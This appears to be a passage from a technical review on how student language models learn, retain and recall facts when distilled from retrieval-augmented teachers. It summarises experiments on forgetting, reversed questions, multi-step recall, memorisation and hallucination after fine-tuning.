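A model can begin to forget a fact between exposures, and a total count doesn't show how long those gaps are. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a family of open models, and inserted invented passages, including one about a government of Mars. In the main comparison, the model saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. The log-probability of the right words rose sharply after each exposure, then fell until the next.

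Let $R(t)$ be the share of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the last peak. Chang and colleagues found that

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

so about as much of the gain disappears between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 10 and 100. They infer that a fact has a "learnability threshold". If the next exposure always comes after the whole gain has faded, the model will never learn the fact, however long training continues. They estimated the threshold by extending fitted lines, and they expect it to vary between kinds of fact.

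Batch size also affects how well a model retains facts. When Chang and colleagues cut the number of text sequences per training step from 2,048 to 128, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the gain faded faster. The longest gap between exposures that still allowed the model to learn a fact, measured in training tokens, became dozens of times shorter. Developers often fine-tune with small batches, so their student models may be especially prone to this forgetting.

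With 3,000 training answers and 32 answers per step, one pass takes 94 steps, so a fact that appears in only one answer recurs every 94 steps. With 300,000 answers, it recurs every 9,375 steps, although three passes still give it three exposures. This longer gap may partly explain why Figuerola Hurtado's adapters recalled less as the collection grew.

A developer can also choose when to repeat each training example. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted a method used with flashcards. Examples that the model predicts well come back after 1 step, then 6, then at growing intervals, while those it predicts badly come back almost at once. They trained two models on recent changes to Wikipedia, reserving up to a fifth of the training for older text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about the older text.

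| Training | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters (%) | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 54.3 | 50.2 |
| New text only | 11.7 | 43.0 |
| Old text returns at random | 25.2 | 46.2 |
| Old text returns on the schedule | 49.0 | 51.6 |

Both review methods used the same nominal share of old text, so the timing and choice of examples made a large difference to the smaller model. Always repeating the examples the model currently predicted worst brought TinyLlama only to 27.4%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of 11.7% suggests that the model had partly lost the ability to answer in the required form. Some of the recovery may therefore come from regaining that ability rather than from recalling facts.

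A fact that a model can no longer state may also come back by itself. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes controlled tests in which recall of old facts collapsed during fine-tuning on new ones, then returned without further exposure to the old facts. When the new answers overlapped with both sets of old answers, recall declined steadily instead. In a pretrained language model, recall returned only if the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, a condition that real documents will often fail to meet.

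### Repeating one wording or varying it

Varying the wording of the training text makes little difference to how much knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li compared models trained 1,000 times on one biography of each person with models trained on about 1,000 different versions. Both stored about 2 bits per parameter. The models trained on a single version did slightly worse because they used some of their capacity on the wording of the sentences. A third set, trained for 25 passes on 40 versions of each biography written by another language model, also came close to 2 bits.

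Over a shorter period, Chang and colleagues found that ten identical passages raised the log-probability of the right words more than ten paraphrases did, but the gain faded faster. By the end of the run, about 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the log-probability was similar in both cases. For the exact trained sentences, the decay constant $a$ was 0.25 with identical passages and 0.21 with paraphrases in a model partway through pretraining. Near the end of pretraining, the values were closer, at 0.20 and 0.18.

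A developer who only wants the student to repeat trained answers can get most of the benefit from extra passes over the training data. But repeating a fact in one form is not enough when the test uses a form the student has not seen for that fact, as *Facts in Stats* (2025) notes in its account of earlier experiments.

### Popular and obscure subjects after fine-tuning

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) come closer to distilling a document collection in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*. Their teacher, a language model, was given the opening summary of each relevant Wikipedia page instead of searching for it, and wrote questions and answers from that text. They then fine-tuned 12 models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on questions about the same subjects.

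The table gives results for PopQA, where an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The models in the last two columns had no fine-tuning and answered with one passage in their input.

| Model | No training, no passage (%) | Fine-tuned, no passage (%) | Top search result (%) | Right page's summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-base | 6.0 | 9.1 | 53.4 | 73.1 |
| StableLM2 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 55.7 | 76.1 |
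| Mistral 7B | 21.5 | 30.7 | 60.1 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 32.8 | 61.5 | 81.3 |

Fine-tuning recovered only a small part of what the models could answer when given the right summary. More training pairs did not necessarily help. Another question generator produced more than 12 times as many pairs, but StableLM2 scored 16.4% after training on them in the same way, slightly below its score without fine-tuning.

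Soudani and colleagues also sorted the subjects into five groups by Wikipedia page views. Fine-tuning helped in every group, and for Mistral and Llama 3 it helped most with the least popular subjects. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that models learn rare facts badly. The training pairs came from page summaries rather than users' questions, so an obscure subject probably appeared in them nearly as often as a famous one. It had also appeared less often in pretraining, which left more for the model to learn.

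Page views are a rough guide to either frequency, because a famous person's page can contain facts that almost no other text mentions. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents about the subject did not by itself predict accuracy when the subject and the answer rarely appeared together.

Later work shows that a model's weights can hold many more of these facts. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method for writing facts directly into a model's weights and tests it on obscure PopQA subjects. Without documents, a model with 1.7 billion parameters then answered 82% of the questions correctly, and one with 4 billion answered 90%. The unmodified model had missed 84% of them. Retrieval did better than this method when each entry in the search index was a single clean sentence, but worse when the entries were longer chunks, as they usually are in practice. The method does not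 train on a teacher's answers, so these results don't show what distillation would achieve.

Studies agree less about how popularity affects the search itself. Soudani and colleagues found that their search systems worked better for obscure subjects, probably because fewer irrelevant pages mentioned them. But *With Argus Eyes* (2026) argues that search systems also have blind spots for rare subjects. According to *RPDR* (2026), one cause is that a system trained to compare meanings may match a common first name such as "John" and overlook the unusual surname.

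Differences between the collections searched may explain the disagreement. Soudani and colleagues searched only pages about subjects in their test sets, while the whole of Wikipedia contains many more people with similar names. In a large collection, therefore, a rare fact may both have few questions about it and be hard to find.

### When the teacher is unsure

With soft targets, an exposure can also be weak because the teacher itself is unsure of the answer. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, sorted factual questions into five groups by a teacher's certainty about the first token of the answer. They measured certainty by entropy,

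$$H = -\sum_v p_T(v) \log p_T(v)$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. By the end of its pretraining, a student with 1 billion parameters had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain group and 5% of those in the least certain.

The teacher had no documents and was not used to train this student, which trained on plain text. He and colleagues used the teacher's certainty only to sort the questions. The two models belong to the same family, so the most likely explanation is that both had trouble with the same facts, many of them presumably rare in their training text.

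In separate experiments, the researchers did use the teacher for distillation, and its uncertainty then weakened the training. Suppose the loss mixes the teacher's distribution and the actual next token with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, as in ResMem. The upward push on the correct token, relative to plain training on text, is then

$$\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha\, p_T-p_S}{1-p_S}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give that token. For a new fact, $p_S$ is close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a teacher that gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 leaves the push almost at full strength (0.98), while a teacher that gives it 0.02 cuts the push to 0.51. He and colleagues measured a reduction to about half for the least certain facts. With soft targets alone, the push would fall to 0.02.

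Distillation clearly reduced factual recall in a student that had already completed its main pretraining. No setting beat plain training, and the losses were largest for the facts on which the teacher was least confident. Using the teacher only where it was confident, and the actual text elsewhere, preserved about 97% of the recall from plain training.

Retrieval might remove this handicap by making the teacher certain about rare facts, and two studies offer some indirect support for this. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and found that retrieved passages raised the probability of the correct answer. Passages from the models' own pretraining text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of new ones, so a passage can help even when the model has already trained on it. In the tests by Soudani and colleagues, the right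 summary also produced large gains, including for the least popular subjects.

However, the effect depends on the search. In the ResMem experiments, passages barely changed the teacher's confidence. A teacher can also become confident in a wrong answer if the search returns a page about someone with a similar name, and soft targets would then push the student strongly towards it.

Even a search that always worked would solve only part of the problem. Plain text already gives the correct token a target of 1, as a perfectly certain teacher would, yet the student trained on it learned just 5% of the least certain facts. A teacher's certainty makes each exposure count fully, but it doesn't give the student more exposures to a fact that appears in only one answer.

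Shenfeld and colleagues' results on the 2025 disasters show that low pretraining frequency alone does not prevent a model from learning a fact. To isolate the effect of the teacher's certainty, a researcher could train two students on the same correct answers, repeated the same number of times, using soft targets from the same teacher. The teacher would have documents in its input when producing targets for one student but not for the other.

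## Whether the facts can be used in new ways

A student model may train on a fact often enough to retain it but still produce it only when a question uses the wording from training. Tests of closed-book students differ widely in how far their questions depart from that wording, so a score of 80% on an easy test may be a weaker result than 40% on a hard one.

### Six tests of one fact

Suppose a student trains on the question "Who is the President of Peru?" and the answer "Martín Vizcarra took office as President of Peru in March 2018". The table lists six ways to test what it learned, roughly from easiest to hardest.

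| Test | What the student gets | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| Trained string | "Martín Vizcarra took office as" | "President of Peru in March 2018" |
| Trained question | "Who is the President of Peru?" | Martín Vizcarra |
| Paraphrase | "Who is Peru's head of state?" | Martín Vizcarra |
| Reversed question | "Which country does Martín Vizcarra lead?" | Peru |
| Two-step inference | "What did Peru's president study at university?" | Civil engineering |
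| Longer task | A request to draft invitations to the leaders of Peru, Chile and Colombia | Three letters, one of them to Vizcarra by name |

The first two tests require only verbatim reproduction, while the other four require flexible use. The two-step question also needs a second fact, which the student may have learned in pretraining or from another answer. The model has to combine facts from its training without any documents, which *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) calls latent multi-hop reasoning. It is usually allowed to write out what it recalls before it answers.

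The order is only approximate. A student can know the president's name and still fail to reproduce a long sentence about him.

### Repeating the trained text

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran the trained-string test on a large scale. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web texts. They trained a student with 1.4 billion parameters to match the teacher's probabilities on the same texts, and fine-tuned another copy of the small model on the texts directly. Each model received 50 tokens of a training text and passed if it wrote the next 50 exactly.

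The teacher repeated 0.33% of the texts, the directly fine-tuned model 0.17% and the distilled student 0.07%. The student also predicted unseen text slightly better than the fine-tuned model, so it did not repeat fewer texts simply because it had learned less. Both other models also repeated 96% of the texts that the student repeated, and these were mostly predictable texts that compress well. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the fine-tuned model had not, and the student repeated only 18 of them.

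Those figures are for soft targets. For hard targets, the teacher wrote its own continuation of each text and a new student trained on the results. This student also passed on 0.07% of the texts, but it repeated 50 of those that only the teacher had memorised, about 2.7 times as many as the soft-target student.

Borkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning forces a small model to raise the probability of text even where its predictions are still uncertain, while soft targets let those predictions stay uncertain. This explanation cannot account for the low rate with hard targets. A more likely reason for that rate is that the teacher continued only about 3,300 of the million texts correctly, so the original wording of the rest hardly ever reached the student. The student repeated roughly 720 of those 3,300, or a little over a fifth.

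This teacher had the texts in its weights and did not search. A retrieval-augmented teacher can copy any sentence from the passage in its input, however hard that sentence is to memorise, so the 0.07% figure can't be used to estimate how much document text its students would repeat, which depends on how often the teacher quotes. The findings about the student probably do apply to students of retrieval-augmented teachers. A small model memorises predictable strings much more easily than unusual ones, and training on a teacher's written answers passes on more of the unusual ones than training on its probabilities. Because a name or a date takes up only a few tokens, a student that can't reproduce 50-token strings could still have memorised most of the facts in them.

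### Keeping a passage but failing questions about it

The opposite can also happen. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021), Wang, Liu and Zhang trained BART, the model from the PAQ study, without a teacher. They used Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about such passages. During training, they hid 30% of each passage and the model learned to restore the missing text. They then hid the words that answered the SQuAD questions and counted how many the model could restore in the original passages.

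Next, they trained the model on questions and answers about most of the passages, then asked it about the rest, which it had also memorised. People judged its answers.

| Passages | Hidden answers restored (%) | Questions answered (%) | Questions answered after writing out the passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 160 | 72.6 | 6.5 | 20.4 |
| 547 | 66.3 | 6.9 | 11.8 |

A model that had never trained on the passages answered 0%, 4.3% and 4.9% of the questions, so memorising them helped only a little. (There were just ten test questions for the 20 passages, so the 30% means three correct answers.)

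Training on questions had also damaged the model's memory of the passages. Afterwards, it could restore only 2% to 11% of the hidden answers, which makes the gap in the table look larger than it was. Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by marking each input as a passage or a question. With 160 passages, the model then restored 51.4% of the hidden answers after the question training, but it answered only 10.8% of the questions. This is better evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in answer to a question.

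The restoring test is easier partly because the model can see the rest of the passage around the gap, while a question gives it only a few words of context. When asked what Southern California is often abbreviated as, the model answered "Southern California". After learning to write out the relevant passage first, it produced the sentence containing "SoCal" and then gave the right answer. RING later used the same approach on a much larger collection.

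A distilled student should suffer less from this problem, because it trains on questions from the start. But it may tie each fact to one question and one answer.

### Several questions and several answers

The usual protection is to vary the training examples. *Doc-to-LoRA* describes distilling a document through many different questions as more robust than distilling it through just one.

The answers can vary too. For PA-RAG, Bhushan and colleagues gave a language model the relevant part of a technical manual and had it write up to five answers to each question, averaging 4.6. A student that sees only one answer may learn to repeat it word for word, a problem they call canonical answer overfitting. The table gives the percentage of reference words that appear in the student's answers when the search missed.

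| Training on the first manual | Score when the search missed |
|---|---|
| One answer per question | 65.8 |
| Several answers, all with the same kind of passage | 71.1 |
| Several answers, with relevant and irrelevant passages mixed | 73.4 |

About 2 of the 7.6 points therefore come from mixing the passages. The rest comes with the extra answers, which varied the wording but also gave the student more exposures to each fact and raised the share of the manual's text that the training data covered from 84.4% to 93.6%. The student also had irrelevant passages in its input during this test, so it was not quite closed-book.

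Other work supports the idea that wording has a separate effect. According to Bhushan and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li found that paraphrases in the pretraining text make it much easier to get a fact out of a model later. Their capacity measurements showed that paraphrases hardly change how much a model stores. Varied wording therefore seems to affect mainly whether the model can recall a fact when asked.

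### Why reversed questions fail

Paraphrases help much less when the test reverses the fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They gave each fact in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order, then tested the model in both orders and scored its answers by exact match.

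| Order in training | Asked in the same order (%) | Asked in reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

When a model had learned facts that put a person's name before the description, and a question then gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. More data, other model sizes, a question-and-answer format, and examples of other people whose facts appeared in both orders did not help.

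The loss explains why nothing forces the model to learn the reverse. Training on a question $x$ with answer $y$ raises $p(y \mid x)$, while the reversed question depends on $p(x \mid y)$. True probabilities obey Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)}$$

but a language model computes the two conditional probabilities from different inputs, and no term in the loss makes them agree. A student can give "Vizcarra" a probability of 0.99 after the question about Peru and still have no idea which country Vizcarra leads.

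Longer answers may not solve this. "Martín Vizcarra is the President of Peru" places the country after the name, but the question has already mentioned Peru. The student can copy the word from the question, so training does little to make it store the link, much as if the student had the document in its input.

The pattern is similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they do not know what GPT-4 was trained on.

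Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch on synthetic data. Given one of a person's details, the models named the right person virtually 0% of the time, whatever the prompt. They were good at stating a detail but poor at simple operations on it, such as saying whether it was even or odd or comparing it with another person's. They managed these operations only when they wrote out the facts first, both in training and in testing. A student may therefore be able to state that Vizcarra took office in 2018 but not whether that was an even year.

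This conflicts with the advice to keep answers short. Short answers probably helped Figuerola Hurtado's adapter, but a student model that learns to reply with only a name isn't trained to write down a fact and reason from it.

Changing the training method can reduce the reversal problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversal task, compared with 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversals. They argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of ordinary text because word and fact frequencies are so uneven. A rare fact may appear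 in only one order.

### Letting the teacher draw the inference

A model can usually reverse a fact that is in its input. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either placed training documents in the input of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on the same documents. They then scored its choice among several possible answers.

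On the invented people from the reversal study, the model with the documents was nearly perfect. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it always chose names it had learned to write as answers.

They then had a model with documents in its input write additional training text, which consisted of rephrasings and reversals of individual sentences and inferences that linked one document to the others. Fine-tuning on this text as well as the originals raised performance on reversals almost to that of the model that had the documents.

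A retrieval-augmented teacher can easily do the same. It can answer "Which country does Martín Vizcarra lead?" from the same passage that answers the original question, and the student can train on both. But the student then learns the reverse as a second fact. If it is later tested on that question or a paraphrase, a correct answer does not show that it can reverse a fact it learned in only one direction.

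Facts with many connections may need less of this help. Lampinen and colleagues also invented a world of 110 categories, with nonsense words for everything in it. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts linked the terms indirectly. For instance, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" could connect eagles back to birds through the wings. Real documents are more like this world than like a list of unconnected people.

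When the documents said only which larger group a category belonged to, even the teacher, which had the documents, had difficulty with questions about what followed from this, and distillation can't give the student inferences that the teacher is unable to make.

Shenfeld and colleagues' student models answered 98% of indirect questions about the 2025 disasters, which gives some reason to expect more from distillation. However, the score covers all indirect questions together, so it doesn't show how a student does on reversals alone.

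### Combining facts from two passages

*Prompt distillation* is context distillation that uses soft targets and trains only an adapter. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* compares it with live search on questions from Squadshifts and HotpotQA. Squadshifts questions can each be answered from a single passage, drawn from product reviews, Wikipedia, newspaper articles or Reddit posts. HotpotQA questions usually require facts from two paragraphs.

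The same model wrote the training questions, answered them using the relevant document, and served as the student. The researchers gave it the right document, so it did not search for one. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-14B's answers that another language model judged correct.

| Questions | Before training | Hard targets | Prompt distillation | Live search, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
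| Amazon reviews | 16.5 | 78.2 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| Wikipedia | 61.9 | 90.2 | 94.9 | 97.1 |
| New York Times | 31.2 | 87.1 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Reddit | 16.7 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| HotpotQA | 43.5 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 83.5 |

The student recovered 94% to 98% of the improvement from live search on single-passage questions, but only 75% on HotpotQA. Llama-3-8B followed the same pattern. It came within 3 points of live search on all four single-passage sets and slightly beat it on Reddit, but scored 73.7% on HotpotQA against 79.5% with search.

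The single-passage result mainly measures how well the student answers paraphrases of its training questions. Each set had about 200 documents and 30,000 training questions, or roughly 150 per document. The model that wrote the training questions never saw the test questions, but it wrote so many that they probably covered most of the tested facts in different words.

The number and variety of training examples mattered a good deal. In tests with Llama, hard targets needed about ten times as many questions to match what soft targets achieved with 20 per test question. Sampling the answers at a high temperature made them more varied and sometimes wrong. This helped with soft targets, since the teacher's probabilities can still indicate the right next token after a poor start, but it lowered scores with hard targets because the student learned the mistakes. A larger teacher did not help overall,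 perhaps because the student spent its training imitating an unfamiliar style.

HotpotQA was a harder test by design, because every training question came from a single paragraph and the student never practised combining two. The student still gained about 30 points, which shows that facts learned separately can help with questions that need two of them. But Qwen already answered 43.5% of these questions before training, so it knew many of the facts involved and may often have needed only one new one. The result does not show how often a student can combine two new facts.

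The same student answered 87.0% of the HotpotQA questions when its input included retrieved passages. Since it could combine most of the facts when they were in its input, much of the shortfall lies in recalling facts from the weights or combining them there.

### Applying what the student learned

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* addresses a different problem, whether to train on the teacher's text or the student's own. The student generates each token unless its probabilities differ from the teacher's by more than a set threshold, in which case the teacher generates that token. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities at every position.

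For example, when asked about a company's marketing team, an untrained student soon drifts into a generic description, which leaves the teacher little to correct. If the teacher writes the token where the student and teacher diverge, the rest of the answer stays on the subject. In one experiment, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1% to 5% by the end.

This method came within 1.4 points of training entirely on the student's own text, while using 38% to 69% fewer training tokens. The teacher received the question with its correct answer and did no searching. Two of the three tests used held-out questions, one about a fictional company's memo and the other about a Wikipedia article on a 2025 cyclone. Each had 100 test questions and more than 1,100 training questions about the same short text, so both again mostly tested paraphrase. None of the tests measured reversed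 or two-step questions separately.

The third test used chemistry questions with four options. Training raised the score of a model with 14 billion parameters from 45.2% to 75.5%, while the untrained model scored 58.4% when a search system supplied four solved examples. Many of the questions, such as which compound could produce a given product, are about molecules that may not have appeared in training. The student had to apply what it had learned, but what it had learned was closer to a method than to a stored fact.

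The same experiments point to a risk for the longer task at the end of the list, drafting the invitations, which requires a student to follow instructions as well as remember the president's name. After training on the chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 72.9% to 47.0% with hard targets and to 49.5% when the student wrote all its own training text. With the mixed method, it fell only to 66.8%. A student could therefore answer every factual question correctly and still be worse than before at tasks that use those facts.

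### Which tests the students have passed

Students have clearly passed the paraphrase test when the teacher had the right document and answered many questions about it. There is less evidence for the other forms of flexible use, and even less when the teacher had to search for the document.

| Test | Teacher or writer given the right text | Teacher that searched |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 78% to 95% after about 150 questions per document | 9.4% on new questions after training on PAQ |
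| Reversed question | Close to perfect in multiple choice, if the training data includes reversals | Apparently untested |
| Two-step inference | 73% on HotpotQA, up from 44% | 19.0% on HotpotQA with ResMem, up from 17.6% |
| Fact used in a longer task | Apparently untested | Apparently untested |

Kharitonov and colleagues tested verbatim reproduction by asking models PAQ questions from their training data. A reader model that used search had checked the answers to these questions. No published experiment seems to have measured how much text a student repeats from the passages its teacher retrieved.

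The two columns are not a fair comparison of teachers, because PAQ and ResMem covered much or all of Wikipedia, used different scoring rules and gave each fact far fewer exposures than 150 questions about one document would. PAQ's reader also checked the answers rather than writing them.

Still, searching could make it harder to teach the student to use facts flexibly. When a question needs two passages, the search system may find only one, because the question often leaves out the name that links them. The teacher would then make most of its mistakes on the questions that would teach the student to combine facts. Developers can avoid this by choosing related passages first and having the teacher write questions that draw on more than one of them, as MEMO does.

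## What the student says when it has not learned the fact

People will ask even a well-trained student about facts it never learned or has forgotten. It can then decline to answer, answer vaguely, or invent something. The training loss makes invention more likely, because a student trained to match a teacher that always gave an answer learns to give one too. Experiments mostly support this, though few used a retrieval-augmented teacher.

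### Biographies written with and without a search

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *FLAME*, as a pilot study for a larger project. They trained Llama-2 7B to write short biographies, using 500 people for training and another 183 for testing, with a mix of nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. Five of the 500 served as examples in the prompt. Before this training, the model wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495 from its weights alone, and ten more with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its input. The teacher was therefore the same model as the student, with retrieval added.

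The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and asked both copies to write biographies of the 183 test people without documents. FActScore, an automatic checker, split each biography into short statements and checked each one.

| Model | Score (% true) | True statements per biography | False statements per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with search | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
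| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with search | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, own biographies only | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference training, search favoured over own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The biographies written with search were much more accurate, but the student trained on them was 2.2 points less accurate than the student trained on the less accurate biographies. The student trained on the search biographies made two more statements per biography, and nearly all of the extra statements were false. The accuracy gap is small for a test on 183 people, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

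The gap was far larger with preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour one of each pair. For a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_S(y_+ \mid x)}{p_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_S(y_- \mid x)}{p_0(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The model can lower this loss by making the preferred answer more probable or by making the rejected one less probable. Here the rejected biographies were the model's own, so training also pushed it away from text based on what it knew. Compared with the model fine-tuned on biographies written with search, it made 11.2 more false statements per biography and 0.8 fewer true ones.

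Preference training can avoid this. The score rose to 41.6% when the model wrote both biographies in each pair and the checker picked the more accurate one.

None of the test people appeared in the training data, so the false statements can't be garbled versions of facts the student had trained on. The student seems to have learned how much detail a biography should contain and to have supplied that much whether or not it knew the facts. The experiment doesn't measure how many facts the student kept about the 495 people in its training data, and the student may have been more accurate about them.

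No one seems to have repeated this comparison on newer models. The largest ones would have fewer gaps in their knowledge, but the small models typically used as students still have many.

### Guessing in the style of the training answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation that fits these results. When a training question lies outside what a model knows, the model has trouble linking it to its answer. It can still lower the loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. The best it can do with a single guess for all of them is

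$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the training answer to question $i$. The question itself does not appear in this formula. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar enough.

In one test of the idea, Llama-2 7B was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, without a teacher, on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. For training questions the model already knew something about, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For unfamiliar ones, the right answer was always B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

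A retrieval-augmented teacher supplies many unfamiliar examples, because the search is meant to provide facts the student lacks, and it answers them specifically and confidently. If Kang and colleagues are right, the student will also answer this way about other unfamiliar subjects, as happened with the biographies.

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-2 fine-tuned on questions and answers about new material. The model answered the questions most like those in its training data, but it did not reason reliably about the material and was prone to inventing answers.

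### New facts that damage old ones

A student can also start to give wrong answers about things it used to know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S, without a teacher model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question 170 times, with varied examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on separate questions.

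The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula described test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

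where the two $N$s count the examples of each kind that the model had learned and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4 points. The measured fall, from the peak to the end of 50 passes, was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage was worst when every training fact was unknown. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

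Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model had picked up a habit of answering without knowledge, partly because it also got worse at kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning the location of an obscure place could make it worse at naming the founder of an unrelated company. The effect on these other questions was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

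Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and found the same pattern. Accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts in the training set. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

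The researchers then tested whether a habit of answering was the cause. If it was, any unknown fact should do about the same damage. They taught models invented facts about places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and the same kind of facts about random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew quickly with the number of such facts. Even a million facts about random codes did almost no damage. This is probably because a model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing one affects the others.

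*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts that have nothing to do with them.

This is good evidence that interference, more than habit, causes the loss of well-known facts. It is weaker evidence for the biographies, where the student often knew little about the people it described. Interference also does not easily explain why unfamiliar questions drew answers of B and C in exactly the proportions used in training. A distilled student may have both problems. Interference is a realistic risk in distillation because real documents are full of ordinary names. ResMem's memory network also turned some of its base model's correct answers into wrong ones.

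### Confidence copied from a hidden solution

Work on reasoning has found a similar failure when the teacher has information that the student lacks. In *DAPD* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a copy of the student that also receives a reference solution to each problem. The teacher does not search for documents, and the training is on-policy, meaning the student learns from its own attempts.

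Wu and colleagues counted "wrong claims", in which the student states an answer it has no basis for and then builds a derivation as if the answer were known. These rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 outputs during training, averaged over five sizes of Qwen3. Meanwhile, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 59.6% to 53.2%.

To find the cause, the researchers left the teacher unchanged and gave the student a completed answer in its input during training, as the teacher already had. Late in training, the student made 45% fewer wrong claims than with the original method, and its accuracy was 6.2 points higher. The mismatch in information between teacher and student therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the teacher. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "privilege illusion" and reports that performance declined late in training when only the teacher or only the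 student received hints.

Wrong claims remained rare, at fewer than 4 in 1,000 outputs. An unsupported step in a proof is also a different error from a false date in a biography. Still, the result supports the general idea that students can copy a teacher's confidence without having the grounds for it. The fix may not suit the teaching of facts, because a similar fix would put the document in the student's input, and the student could then copy facts from it instead of storing them.

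### Students that seem more faithful, and one that does not

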